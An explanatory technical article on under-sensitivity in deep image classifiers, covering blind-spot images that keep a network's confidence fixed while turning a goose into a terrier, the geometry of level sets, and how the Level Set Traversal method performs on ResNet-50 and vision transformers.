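# Under-sensitivity of deep vision networks: large image changes that leave a classifier's confidence unchanged

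## Two ways an image classifier can disagree with people

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for what it shows, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for that label. Under-sensitivity, also known as excessive invariance, is a failure in which the label and score stay the same even though the picture has changed into something a person would label differently. It is less well known than the opposite failure, the adversarial example, in which changes too small for people to notice cause the classifier to return a different label.

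In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of a goose in small steps until it was almost indistinguishable from a photograph of a Scottish terrier. Their classifier was ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its confidence in "goose" stayed close to 1 from the first picture to the last, yet the network easily distinguishes the two unaltered photographs. According to the researchers' slides, *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, its confidence in "goose" is 0.997 for the original goose and 0 for the terrier, while its confidence in "Scottish terrier" is 0 for the goose and 1.0 for the terrier.

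In this experiment, the goose photograph is the source image and the terrier photograph is the target image. The altered picture is a blind-spot image, which looks like the target but which the classifier assigns to the source's class with the same confidence.

### What the network computes

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so every such picture is a point in 150,528-dimensional space, and altering the picture moves the point.

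A deep network puts these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, its activations, from the list before. The last layer returns one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, zₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The value pⱼ is the confidence in class j, and the predicted label is the class with the highest confidence. Because of the exponentials, a modest lead in the logits produces a confidence close to 1. With only two classes, a lead of 5.8 gives a confidence of 0.997. The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.997 are right 997 times in 1,000.

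ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture so that the same detector for an edge or a patch of fur works at every position. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into square patches and compute, at each layer, how much each patch should draw on the others. Balasubramanian and colleagues found blind-spot images for both. Both kinds of network also have a gradient, which measures how the confidence would respond to a tiny change in each of the 150,528 inputs. The gradient points in the direction that raises confidence fastest, and most methods for making deceptive pictures rely on it.

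Several distances can measure how much a picture has changed. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single number. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the ℓ2 distance divided by √d (about 388 for the pictures here), which makes it a typical change per number. None of these measures whether the picture's meaning has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of ℓ2 size 19 has replaced the bird with a pineapple. When they instead add random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the photograph, the goldfinch is still there.

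### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

Whether a change to a picture matters depends on the task. When the task is to name objects, the standard is what people would say. Researchers formalize this standard as an oracle, a function O that returns the right label for any picture. Nobody has such a function, so experiments use a group of people instead. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed only if at least about 70% of their human labellers agreed on the new one. Their oracle also has a "garbage class" for pictures that people cannot label, which keeps random noise out of their definition.

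Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change semantic if it alters the oracle label and a nuisance if it does not. A classifier is over-sensitive when its output changes under a nuisance, and under-sensitive when its output stays the same under a semantic change. Each failure has its own kind of adversarial example. In the definitions of Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an algorithm starts from a legitimate picture x and produces a new picture x′. Then x′ is

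- a sensitivity-based adversarial example if O(x′) = O(x) but the network's output for x′ differs from its output for x by more than a set amount;
- an invariance-based adversarial example if O(x′) ≠ O(x) but the network's output is the same for both.

Tramèr and colleagues give an example of invariance-based disagreement. They turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, but networks with too much invariance still label it 3.

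An image classifier needs some invariance. It should recognize a goose on the left or the right of the frame, at noon or at dusk. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) say that object recognition must often be invariant to pose and the direction of illumination, and they think it plausible that networks acquire such invariances simply from training on recognition tasks. The invariance becomes excessive when it extends to changes that, for people, turn the object into a different one.

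Erring on the side of more invariance also carries risk. Jacobsen and colleagues consider the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No perturbation can change its answer, so it has no over-sensitivity. But it is as under-sensitive as a classifier can be, because any image can be turned into any other without affecting the output.

### How much has to stay the same

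"The output is the same" can mean several things, some stricter than others. If two pictures produce identical activations at some layer of a network, everything computed from that layer is identical too, including the logits, the confidences and the label. The pictures that share a given picture's activations at a layer are therefore a subset of those that share its logits, which are a subset of those that share its label. Feather and colleagues conclude that in networks that only pass information forward, invariance never decreases from one stage to the next, because a later stage cannot recover a difference that an earlier stage has lost.

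None of these implications holds in reverse. Two pictures can match at a late layer and differ at all the earlier ones. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so equal probabilities do not imply equal logits. Two pictures can also both be labeled "goose" with confidences of 0.997 and 0.4.

Two images that get the same probability for every class also get the same label. Matching confidence in just one class guarantees the same label only when that confidence is above one half, because no other class can then score higher. At 0.3, "goose" might rank first or third. The confidence for the goose-to-terrier pictures is far above one half, so their label is the same.

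Balasubramanian and colleagues define two sets using the classifier's confidence in a single class. The level set contains all inputs that receive exactly a given confidence, and the superlevel set contains all inputs that receive at least that confidence. Matching confidence is a weaker condition than matching activations, but a stronger one than matching labels when the confidence is high.

### One image, both kinds of adversarial example

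Write s for the source photograph of the goose, t for the target photograph of the terrier, b for the blind-spot image, and D for the label that the classifier predicts. Compared with the goose,

O(b) ≠ O(s) and D(b) = D(s),

which makes b an invariance-based adversarial example. Compared with the terrier,

O(b) = O(t) and D(b) ≠ D(t),

which makes it a sensitivity-based one. The picture b is the same in both lines. Only the photograph beside it has changed, and *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* accordingly describes the move as a change of reference. It works for any picture on which people and the classifier disagree, provided there is a correctly classified picture of each of the two classes to hold it against.

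Judged only by its distance from its target, a blind-spot image is a fairly ordinary adversarial example of that target. Balasubramanian and colleagues used around 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, with five targets each, and measured the distance between each blind-spot image and its target. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the average RMSE was 0.008 and the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.046, or about 12 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The first adversarial examples for deep networks were about as close to their originals. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports an average RMSE of 0.0065 over 64 pictures for AlexNet, a leading network of the time.

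A toy problem from Jacobsen and colleagues shows how a single flaw can produce both failures. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. The classifier computes a point's length from only 490 of its coordinates and compares that length with a threshold. It is nearly always right on random test points, because the ten missing coordinates account for only 2% of the squared length on average.

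Adding enough length in the ten missing coordinates moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer sphere. This changes the right answer but leaves the computed length the same. Shifting enough of an outer-sphere point's length into those ten coordinates moves it along the sphere, so the right answer stays the same, but the computed length drops below the threshold and the label flips. Both changes produce a point on the outer sphere with too much of its length in coordinates the classifier leaves out.

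The starting point still matters in practice. Sensitivity-based attacks fail when starting from the inner sphere and invariance-based attacks fail when starting from the outer one, so someone who tried only one kind of attack from the wrong sphere would conclude that the classifier was sound.

### What a finding must add to an ordinary mistake

Tramèr and colleagues point out a loophole in the definition of an invariance-based adversarial example. If the change may be of any size and only the classifier's final label has to stay the same, an attack on a picture of an 8 can use any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. That digit meets the definition because its oracle label differs and its predicted label is the same, but the classifier has only made an ordinary error, as every imperfect classifier does. Jacobsen and colleagues try to exclude such errors by requiring that an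 algorithm create x′ from x, but this does not help much, since an algorithm could look up a known mistake in a table.

Tramèr and colleagues close the loophole by requiring x′ to lie within a fixed distance ε of x. A random misclassified digit will rarely be that close, and any image that qualifies is a modest change to x that people nevertheless see as a different class. The bound also suits their aim of testing whether defences against over-sensitivity make under-sensitivity worse. The 2018 definition sets no limit on distance. It instead requires the two images to produce the same activations in an intermediate layer or the same logits, which a chance misclassification is unlikely to do.

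The goose image has neither safeguard. It changes a great deal, and only the classifier's confidence in one class stays fixed. The final picture alone would show little more than that a terrier image can be adversarially labeled "goose", which nobody would have doubted. Even the free choice of source and target adds little, because a targeted adversarial attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class, offers the same freedom. The result's significance therefore depends on the path between the two pictures, along which confidence stays high throughout, and on how much of the surrounding space has the same property. Balasubramanian and colleagues seem to agree, since they write that the existence of level sets is "not very significant in itself" and stress how far the sets extend.

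### A short history

Researchers discovered over-sensitivity first, well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work from 2004 on spam filters, which showed that a few carefully chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear classifier while the message stayed readable. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks in 2013 and coined the term "adversarial examples". They assumed that a tiny change cannot alter what a picture shows, so they did not need to ask people about each altered picture. Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge named the opposite failure in 2018 and were the first to study it systematically, using invertible networks, whose computations can also be run backwards. Work on handwritten digits followed in 2019 and 2020. In 2023 Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the study to general convolutional networks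 and transformers with a method that needs only gradients, and Feather and colleagues tested whether people can recognise the pictures that a network treats as equivalent. Both failures persist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe adversarial examples as still unsolved after more than a decade, and find that networks confidently assign to each class a vast set of images that people would never put there.

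## Why so many image changes leave confidence unchanged

The confidence in "goose" is one number computed from the 150,528 numbers that make up the picture. Keeping it fixed puts one condition on the picture, which leaves 150,527 independent ways for the picture to vary. Much of the geometry of under-sensitivity follows from this count, but the count is the same for a good classifier and a bad one, which is the main reason to be careful with it.

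### Constant confidence and the gradient

Let g be a function that takes a picture of d numbers and returns one number, such as the confidence in "goose". Let γ(t) be a smooth path of pictures along which g keeps the value c. Since g(γ(t)) = c for every t, the rate of change of g along the path is zero. By the chain rule, that rate is the inner product of the gradient and the direction of travel:

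0 = d/dt g(γ(t)) = ⟨∇g(γ(t)), γ′(t)⟩

An inner product of zero means that the two vectors are perpendicular. A path of constant confidence therefore runs perpendicular to the gradient at every point, just as a walker on a hillside stays at the same height by moving across the slope.

Balasubramanian and colleagues state the consequence for dimension in a lemma. They call a level set regular if the gradient is nonzero at every point on it. If g is continuously differentiable, each regular level set is a (d − 1)-dimensional submanifold, a possibly curved surface on which d − 1 coordinates fix a position locally. The proof uses the implicit function theorem. At any point of the level set, at least one partial derivative of g is nonzero, say the one for the first pixel value, x₁. Then for every small change to the other d − 1 values, exactly one nearby value of x₁ keeps g equal to c. On the sphere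 x² + y² + z² = 1, for example, the gradient of x² + y² + z² points straight outwards and is never zero, so the surface has two dimensions. For an ImageNet picture, d is 150,528, so a regular level set has 150,527 dimensions.

Most adversarial attacks step along the gradient, the one direction perpendicular to the level set. A small step of length ε in a unit direction a changes g by about ε⟨∇g, a⟩, with an error of order ε². This change is largest along the gradient and zero to first order at right angles to it, which are the directions used to search for blind-spot images. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√d, so for an ImageNet picture a small random step has roughly 1/388 of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient.

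Keeping all the class probabilities fixed rules out surprisingly few more directions. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, show that with C classes, at most C − 1 independent directions affect the probabilities to leading order. The probabilities add up to 1, so their C gradients add up to zero and span at most C − 1 dimensions. Moving a short distance in any direction perpendicular to all of these gradients leaves every probability nearly constant. For ImageNet, at least 150,528 − 999 = 149,529 dimensions remain, which Grementieri and Fioresi call the noise directions.

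### Linear scores

The simplest classifier score is linear, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + c, where w is a fixed list of weights. Its gradient is w everywhere, so adding any v with ⟨w, v⟩ = 0 leaves the score unchanged, however large v is. For example, with three pixels and w = (1, 1, 1), the change (5, −3, −2) has no effect on the score.

In this case one can work out how close a picture can come to a target t while keeping the score of a source s. If pixel values may take any value, the nearest such picture lies at a distance of

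|f(t) − f(s)| / ‖w‖

from t, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose that every one of the 150,528 weights is 0.1 or −0.1, so that ‖w‖ is about 39, and that the scores of s and t differ by 20. The nearest picture is then about 0.5 from the target in ℓ2 distance, an RMSE of about 0.0013, which nobody would notice. A longer weight vector brings the blind-spot image closer still. The steep gradient that makes a classifier over-sensitive therefore also makes its blind-spot images more convincing.

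### ReLU networks

A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks place ReLUs between linear layers. In these networks, the ReLUs divide the space of images into regions. Within a region no ReLU switches on or off, so each logit is a linear function of the image x plus a constant, ⟨w, x⟩ + c, where w and c depend on the logit and the region. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) treats the image classifiers ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 as piecewise linear in this way.

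These networks do not quite meet the lemma's condition, because the gradient jumps where two regions meet. Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* that, for almost any choice of weights, the sensitive directions change abruptly there. But these points lie in a finite collection of hyperplanes, which have no volume, so the level set gets creases and is otherwise unaffected.

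Suppose a straight path passes through n regions, in which a logit has the gradients w₁, …, wₙ. A direction v has no effect on the logit in any of these regions if ⟨wᵢ, v⟩ = 0 for every i. These are n equations in d unknowns, so the solutions typically form a space of d − n dimensions, or more if some of the gradients are linear combinations of others. With d = 150,528, a path through 1,000 regions typically leaves a 149,528-dimensional space of such directions.

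Balasubramanian and colleagues found long straight paths of high confidence and take them as a sign that the hyperplanes of different regions overlap over long distances. The count alone probably cannot explain such paths. ResNet-50 has around nine million ReLU outputs per picture, and any unit that is on for the goose and off for the terrier must switch somewhere on the line between them. If only 2% of the units differ, n is around 180,000, more than d, and the formula no longer guarantees any shared directions. A straight path could then keep a constant score only if the gradients in different regions are far from independent, or if their effects happen to cancel.

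### Full-rank matrices

Some functions have no exact level sets to move along, because no two inputs share an output. One example is f(x) = Ax, where A is a square matrix of full rank. If Ax₁ = Ax₂, then A(x₁ − x₂) = 0, so x₁ = x₂. For such functions, we can still ask how much the input can change while the output barely changes.

The singular value decomposition factors A as UΣVᵀ, where U and V preserve lengths and Σ is diagonal, with positive entries called singular values. An input step of length 1 changes the output by at least the smallest singular value and at most the largest. The corresponding columns of V are the least and most sensitive input directions.

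For A = diag(10, 1, 0.01), these directions are the coordinate axes. Changing the output by 0.1 requires a step of 0.01 along the first axis but a step of 10 along the third. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, changing the third pixel from black to white changes the output by only 0.01.

The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, here 10/0.01 = 1,000. Rescaling the matrix does not change this ratio. Dividing A by 10 gives diag(1, 0.1, 0.001), which amplifies nothing but shrinks changes in the third pixel a thousandfold. Multiplying A by 100 gives diag(1000, 100, 1), which preserves changes in the third pixel but magnifies changes in the first a thousandfold. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this an inescapable compromise between over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity.

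A badly conditioned matrix necessarily responds much more weakly to some input changes than to others, but the analogy with classifiers is limited. An ImageNet classifier maps 150,528 input values to 1,000 class scores, so for any image, some small changes have no first-order effect on the scores and others have a weak one. More importantly, singular values don't show whether a change affects what the image depicts. A good classifier should be badly conditioned, because it should respond strongly to the difference between a beak and a muzzle and hardly at all to the lighting.

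For a non-linear network, the Jacobian J replaces this matrix. It contains the partial derivative of every output with respect to every input, and it also differs from picture to picture. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) describes local sensitivity through the matrix JᵀJ. A small step εv changes the output by a squared distance of about ε²vᵀJᵀJv, so the eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the directions that the network amplifies or suppresses around that picture.

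Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, computed the singular values of each layer in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes). In the wider network, the largest singular value grew over the first five layers while the small ones shrank, so the network became more sensitive in some directions and less sensitive in others. These networks had no skip connections, which in a ResNet add a layer's input to its output. According to *Transforming Rank* (2026), networks without them lose effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that still have an appreciable effect) as each layer's small losses compound, and skip connections restore it. Skip connections may weaken the effect in ResNet-50, but they evidently do not prevent blind-spot images.

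### Where networks discard information

The first layer of a network can discard some image changes completely. If that layer is linear and outputs fewer numbers than it takes in, it has a null space, a set of changes that it maps to zero, so they never reach the later layers. In *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, Li and Short (2024) trained a small network on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Its first layer has 32 units and a null space of 752 dimensions. They took the part of a 7 that lies in the null space and added a faint copy of the part of a 2 that lies outside it. The result looks like a noisy 7, but the network labels it 2 with 99.9% confidence. Li and Short point out that training on such pictures cannot fix this, since the null space comes from the architecture.

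Convolutional networks usually don't have this weakness. A change leaves a convolutional layer's output unaffected only if it lies in the null space of every filter, and Li and Short consider it unlikely that several filters share such a direction. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters and outputs about five times as many numbers as it takes in.

A vision transformer first uses a linear map to turn each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed the null space of this map for several published models. A null space must exist whenever a patch contains more numbers than its embedding.

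| Model | Patch size | Numbers per patch | Embedding size | Null-space dimensions | Share of input dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 87.5% |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 75% |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 50% |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 | 0.3% |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0% |

In ViT-small with large patches, seven eighths of all input dimensions have no effect on anything the network computes. The share of visible content lost may be smaller, because the visible content of photographs is spread very unevenly over the dimensions, and those with no effect (the null space) may hold mostly fine texture. As an example, Liu and colleagues show a photograph whose prediction stays identical when a noise pattern is laid over it.

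The information that ReLUs discard depends on the picture. A positive output reveals the exact input to its unit, but an output of 0 reveals only that the input was not positive. Behrmann and colleagues use this to work out which pictures produce the same outputs in a layer. Each positive output gives an equation for the picture, and each zero gives an inequality. With enough independent equations, only one picture fits. Otherwise a whole set of pictures may fit, and that set can be bounded or unbounded. In a digit network with 3,500 first-layer units, 784 positive outputs were enough to fix all 784 pixels. Between 723 and 784 positive outputs, both bounded and unbounded sets occurred. The bounded sets were too small to allow visible changes. In a network with only 100 first-layer units, however, the researchers altered a 3 to look like a 6 and like a 4 without changing any first-layer output.

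Pooling discards position. Near its end, ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 feature maps over a 7 by 7 grid, reducing 100,352 numbers to 2,048. Any rearrangement within the grid that preserves these averages has no effect on the output. The final projection then reduces the 2,048 numbers to 1,000 logits, and this step alone would be enough to let many image changes leave confidence unchanged. The invertible networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* preserve every difference between images through all their layers and lose information only at the end, when the classifier uses some of the numbers as logits and discards the rest.

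### Softmax saturation

The softmax function adds further slack. Suppose that one of 1,000 classes has the logit z and the other 999 have the logit 0. The confidence in the first class is then

p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + 999)

which is 0.957 for z = 10 and 0.9997 for z = 15. A third of the top logit can disappear and the confidence drops by only four percentage points. The derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), as follows from the general formula in Novelli and colleagues. It is about 0.04 at z = 10 and 0.0003 at z = 15, so the more confident the classifier already is, the less its confidence responds to a given change in the logits. At z = 25 the confidence differs from 1 by about 0.00000001, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. The computed confidence is then exactly 1 throughout a solid region of pictures, and the level set has all d dimensions.

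Two images can get exactly the same confidence from different logits. With a top logit of 10, for example, the confidence is 0.957 if the other 999 logits are all 0, and also if one rival class has a logit of 6.9 and the other 998 are far below zero. The classifier has a clear second choice only in the second case.

### What the dimension count leaves open

Average brightness is also a single number computed from 150,528 pixel values, so its level sets have 150,527 dimensions. A flawless classifier whose confidence varied smoothly would have level sets of the same dimension. Extra insensitivity can make a network harder to attack. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-small to make it even less sensitive to noise that already had little effect on its output. Its accuracy under a standard one-step gradient attack rose from 13.8% to 26.0%, although fine-tuning with random noise also raised it to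 23.2%.

A level set can also have many dimensions and still be small. For example, if a classifier's confidence in "goose" is exp(−‖x − s‖²), where s is the goose photograph, the images with a confidence of 0.99 form a 150,527-dimensional sphere of radius about 0.1 around s. Every image on that sphere is indistinguishable from the original photograph.

The level sets of real networks are less regular, and different parts of them contain different kinds of images. When Grementieri and Fioresi moved along the noise directions of a digit classifier, the digits turned into noise that was meaningless to people, but the network kept classifying them with high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead reached a recognisable picture of a terrier while the network's confidence in the original class stayed the same. The dimension count allows both results but predicts neither, so whether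 a level set reaches recognisable pictures of other classes has to be tested by experiment.

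## Moving from one image to another at constant confidence

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran that experiment with an algorithm they call Level Set Traversal. It starts at the source photograph and moves towards the target in a few hundred small steps, removing from each step the part that would change the classifier's confidence in the source class. If it gets close to the target before the confidence drops, it has found a blind-spot image and a path of high-confidence images leading to it.

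*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) described a walk of this kind before the name existed. It introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label that a classifier returns. In one example, the attack starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian and tries random steps that bring the picture closer to a photograph of a tiger cat, keeping a step only if the label stays the same. After about 10,000 queries, people see a cat with no trace of the dog, but the label is still "Dalmatian". Brendel and colleagues presented this as a targeted adversarial attack on the cat photograph, and the goose and terrier example can be read the same way.

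The Boundary Attack follows the border between two classes, where the two highest confidences are equal, so neither can exceed one half. By contrast, Level Set Traversal keeps the confidence high, but it needs the gradient to do so.

### One step of the algorithm

Let x be the current picture, which is the source s at the start, let t be the target, and let p(x) be the confidence in the source's class. A correction q starts at zero. Each iteration has seven lines:

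1. Δ = t − x, the difference that remains between the picture and the target.
2. u = the gradient of −ln p(x), the cross-entropy loss that networks minimise in training. It points in the direction that lowers the confidence fastest.
3. a = ⟨u, Δ⟩ / ‖u‖², which makes a·u the part of Δ that lies along the gradient.
4. m = η(Δ − a·u), a small fraction η of what is left of Δ after removing that part.
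5. q ← clip(q − εu, −ε, ε), a correction that raises the confidence and changes no pixel value by more than ε.
6. x′ = x + m + q, the proposed new picture.
7. If p(s) − p(x′) > δ, stop and return x. Otherwise x′ becomes the current picture.

Suppose an image consists of three numbers, x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.7), with a target t = (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) and a gradient u = (1, 1, 0). The difference t − x is (0.6, 0.2, −0.3). Its inner product with u is 0.8 and ‖u‖² is 2, so a = 0.4 and the part along the gradient is (0.4, 0.4, 0). Subtracting that part leaves (0.2, −0.2, −0.3), which is perpendicular to u. With η = 0.01, the step is (0.002, −0.002, −0.003). The second number moves away from its target value to offset the rise in the first, but the image as a whole gets closer to the target.

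Many directions are perpendicular to the gradient, and line 4 selects the one that reduces the distance to the target fastest. The source and target therefore fully determine the path, whereas two runs of the Boundary Attack with the same source and target take different routes.

Line 5 pushes the confidence back up after a perpendicular step, which preserves it only to first order. When the level set is curved, a straight step of finite length leaves it, and the confidence can drop. The derivative of −ln p with respect to the class's own logit is p − 1, so each new gradient adds very little to the correction while the confidence is close to 1 and more once it has dropped.

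In the published listing, the correction carries over from one iteration to the next, and the cap applies to the running total. Sadasivan (2025) repeats this listing in *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI*. Balasubramanian and colleagues also describe clipping a fresh gradient at every step, and they smooth the corrections with an exponential moving average. This smoothing affects the shape of the result.

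Line 7 limits how far the confidence may fall below the source image's, but not how far it may rise. The path therefore stays in a superlevel set, rather than a level set as the algorithm's name suggests.

### Settings and cost

For ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues used η = 0.01, ε = 0.002, δ = 0.2 and up to 400 steps. A correction of 0.002 is about half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For CIFAR-10, they used δ = 0.25 and up to 300 steps, leaving the other settings the same. The confidence rarely fell nearly as much as permitted.

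With δ = 0.2, confidence on a goose photograph that starts at 0.997 cannot fall below 0.797, which is above one half, so the label cannot change either. Less confident models lack this guarantee. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the same study have average source confidences between 0.63 and 0.75, and after a drop of 0.25 another class can score higher.

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack for comparison, repeatedly steps along the gradient and pulls the picture back whenever it moves beyond a fixed distance from the original. On one RTX A5000 graphics card, a batch of 100 pictures took 25.1 seconds for 100 steps of that attack and 101.8 seconds for 400 steps of Level Set Traversal. Both take about 0.25 seconds per step, so Level Set Traversal took longer because it ran more steps. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, needed about 1.2 million evaluations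 of ResNet-50 per picture to converge fully.

### The linear case

If the classifier's score is linear, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + c, the gradient direction never changes and no correction is necessary. One can then follow the whole walk on paper. Split t − s into a part along w and a part v perpendicular to it. Each step shrinks the perpendicular part by a factor of 1 − η and leaves the other part alone. After k steps the remaining difference is

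t − xₖ = (1 − η)ᵏ v + ((f(t) − f(s)) / ‖w‖²) w

The first term shrinks toward zero. The second stays, so the walk ends at a distance of |f(t) − f(s)| / ‖w‖ from the target. In the three-number example, if the score is the sum of the first two numbers, the walk ends at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which has the same score as the source, 0.6. Its distance from the target is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57.

The walk from the source ends at the picture closest to the target among all those with the source's score. An attacker who starts from the target and looks for the smallest change that produces that score arrives at the same picture. This blind-spot image is therefore the target's smallest adversarial example, and its distance from the target measures how over-sensitive the classifier is there.

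This distance depends on the direction of w but not on its length, because the score gap grows in proportion to that length. The distance is the length of the component of t − s along w. If the weights line up with the visible differences between geese and terriers, the walk stops while the picture still looks partly like a goose, and a terrier photograph is hard to attack. Both failures are severe if the weights are almost at right angles to those differences, because the walk can then bring in nearly everything that makes a terrier look like a terrier, and a faint change is enough to fool the classifier.

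Salvatore and colleagues propose a related link for deep networks. If the region that a network confidently assigns to a class fills most of the space of images, every picture lies close to it, and a small perturbation is enough to move the picture into it. Across 18 networks, they found that networks with lower-dimensional regions had regions farther from other pictures and were more accurate under attack. This correlation cannot prove the mechanism, but it is what we would expect from the linear calculation.

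### How close the pictures come to their targets

Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the final distances for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. They tested an ordinarily trained version of each and an adversarially trained version, which had learned from pictures perturbed as harmfully as possible within an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255. Besides RMSE and ℓ∞, they used two measures meant to be closer to human perception. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS compares the activations that two pictures produce in a trained network, here AlexNet, and equals 0 for identical pictures.

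| Model | RMSE | ℓ∞ | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

For the two normal models, the average change per number is two to three brightness steps out of 255. With adversarial training, the walk ends about four times as far from the target by RMSE. At least one number in a typical picture is off by around three quarters of the full range, but the low RMSE means such large differences must be rare.

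Some remnants of the source image are visible. In one output of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a meerkat shows faint traces of the source, a terrier. The traces are clearer for the adversarially trained DeiT-S, but its outputs still look much more like the target than the source. The linear case predicts this direction of change, since the walk should stop earlier when the network is harder to attack at the target.

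The gap between normally and adversarially trained networks is wider on CIFAR-10. With a normally trained WideResNet, the final images had an average RMSE of 0.020 from their targets. With three adversarially trained ones, the average was between 0.109 and 0.127, or about 30 brightness steps. SSIM was between 0.70 and 0.74 for the adversarially trained networks, compared with 0.985 for the normal one.

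Balasubramanian and colleagues infer what people would see from these measures and from looking at the pictures. This carries little risk for the normal ResNet-50, because a terrier photograph with changes this faint still shows a terrier. For the adversarially trained DeiT-S, parts of another object remain visible in the image, so a panel of human labellers would have strengthened the case.

### How little the confidence condition slows the walk

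If nothing held the walk back, each step would close 1% of the remaining distance, leaving a fraction 0.99ᵏ of the original distance after k steps. Comparing this with the measured distances shows how much keeping the confidence high slows the walk. The measurements below come from tests on 500 ImageNet pictures with the normal ResNet-50. The last column assumes a starting RMSE of 0.385, chosen to match the result at 100 steps.

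| Steps | 0.99 to the power of the step count | Measured RMSE | RMSE if nothing slowed the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The two columns agree to the third decimal place in every row but the last. A separate run with η = 0.001 supports the assumed starting distance. After 400 steps, the predicted RMSE is 0.258, which is 67% of that distance, and the measured RMSE is 0.257.

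The walk is almost exactly a cross-fade, in which one picture fades out as another fades in. After 69 steps the picture is half goose and half terrier, and after 400 it is about 98% terrier and 2% goose. A faint pattern added to this blend keeps the classifier's confidence up.

The ℓ∞ distance gives an idea of its size. No two pixel values differ by more than 1, so after 400 steps the unfinished cross-fade can account for a difference of at most 0.018 in any pixel value. The measured average is about 0.046, so the rest must come from the two terms that involve the gradient, the removal in line 4 and the correction in line 5. The cap of 0.002 applies only to a single step, so the effects of many steps can add up to more than that.

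Balasubramanian and colleagues also varied the step size, η. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 brought the RMSE down to 0.008 in 100 steps, which takes 400 steps at the default setting. With the larger step size, Level Set Traversal takes no more computation than the 100-step attack. However, the RMSE varies more between images, with a standard deviation of 0.012 instead of 0.001, probably because the confidence check ended a few walks early.

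With η = 0.05 and 400 steps, a walk that did not have to preserve confidence would end so close to the target image that an ordinary image file could not store the difference. ResNet-50's blind-spot images end an average of 0.004 from their targets, so preserving confidence adds roughly that much distance. This may overstate the typical effect, since the standard deviation of 0.013 suggests that a few failed walks raise the average.

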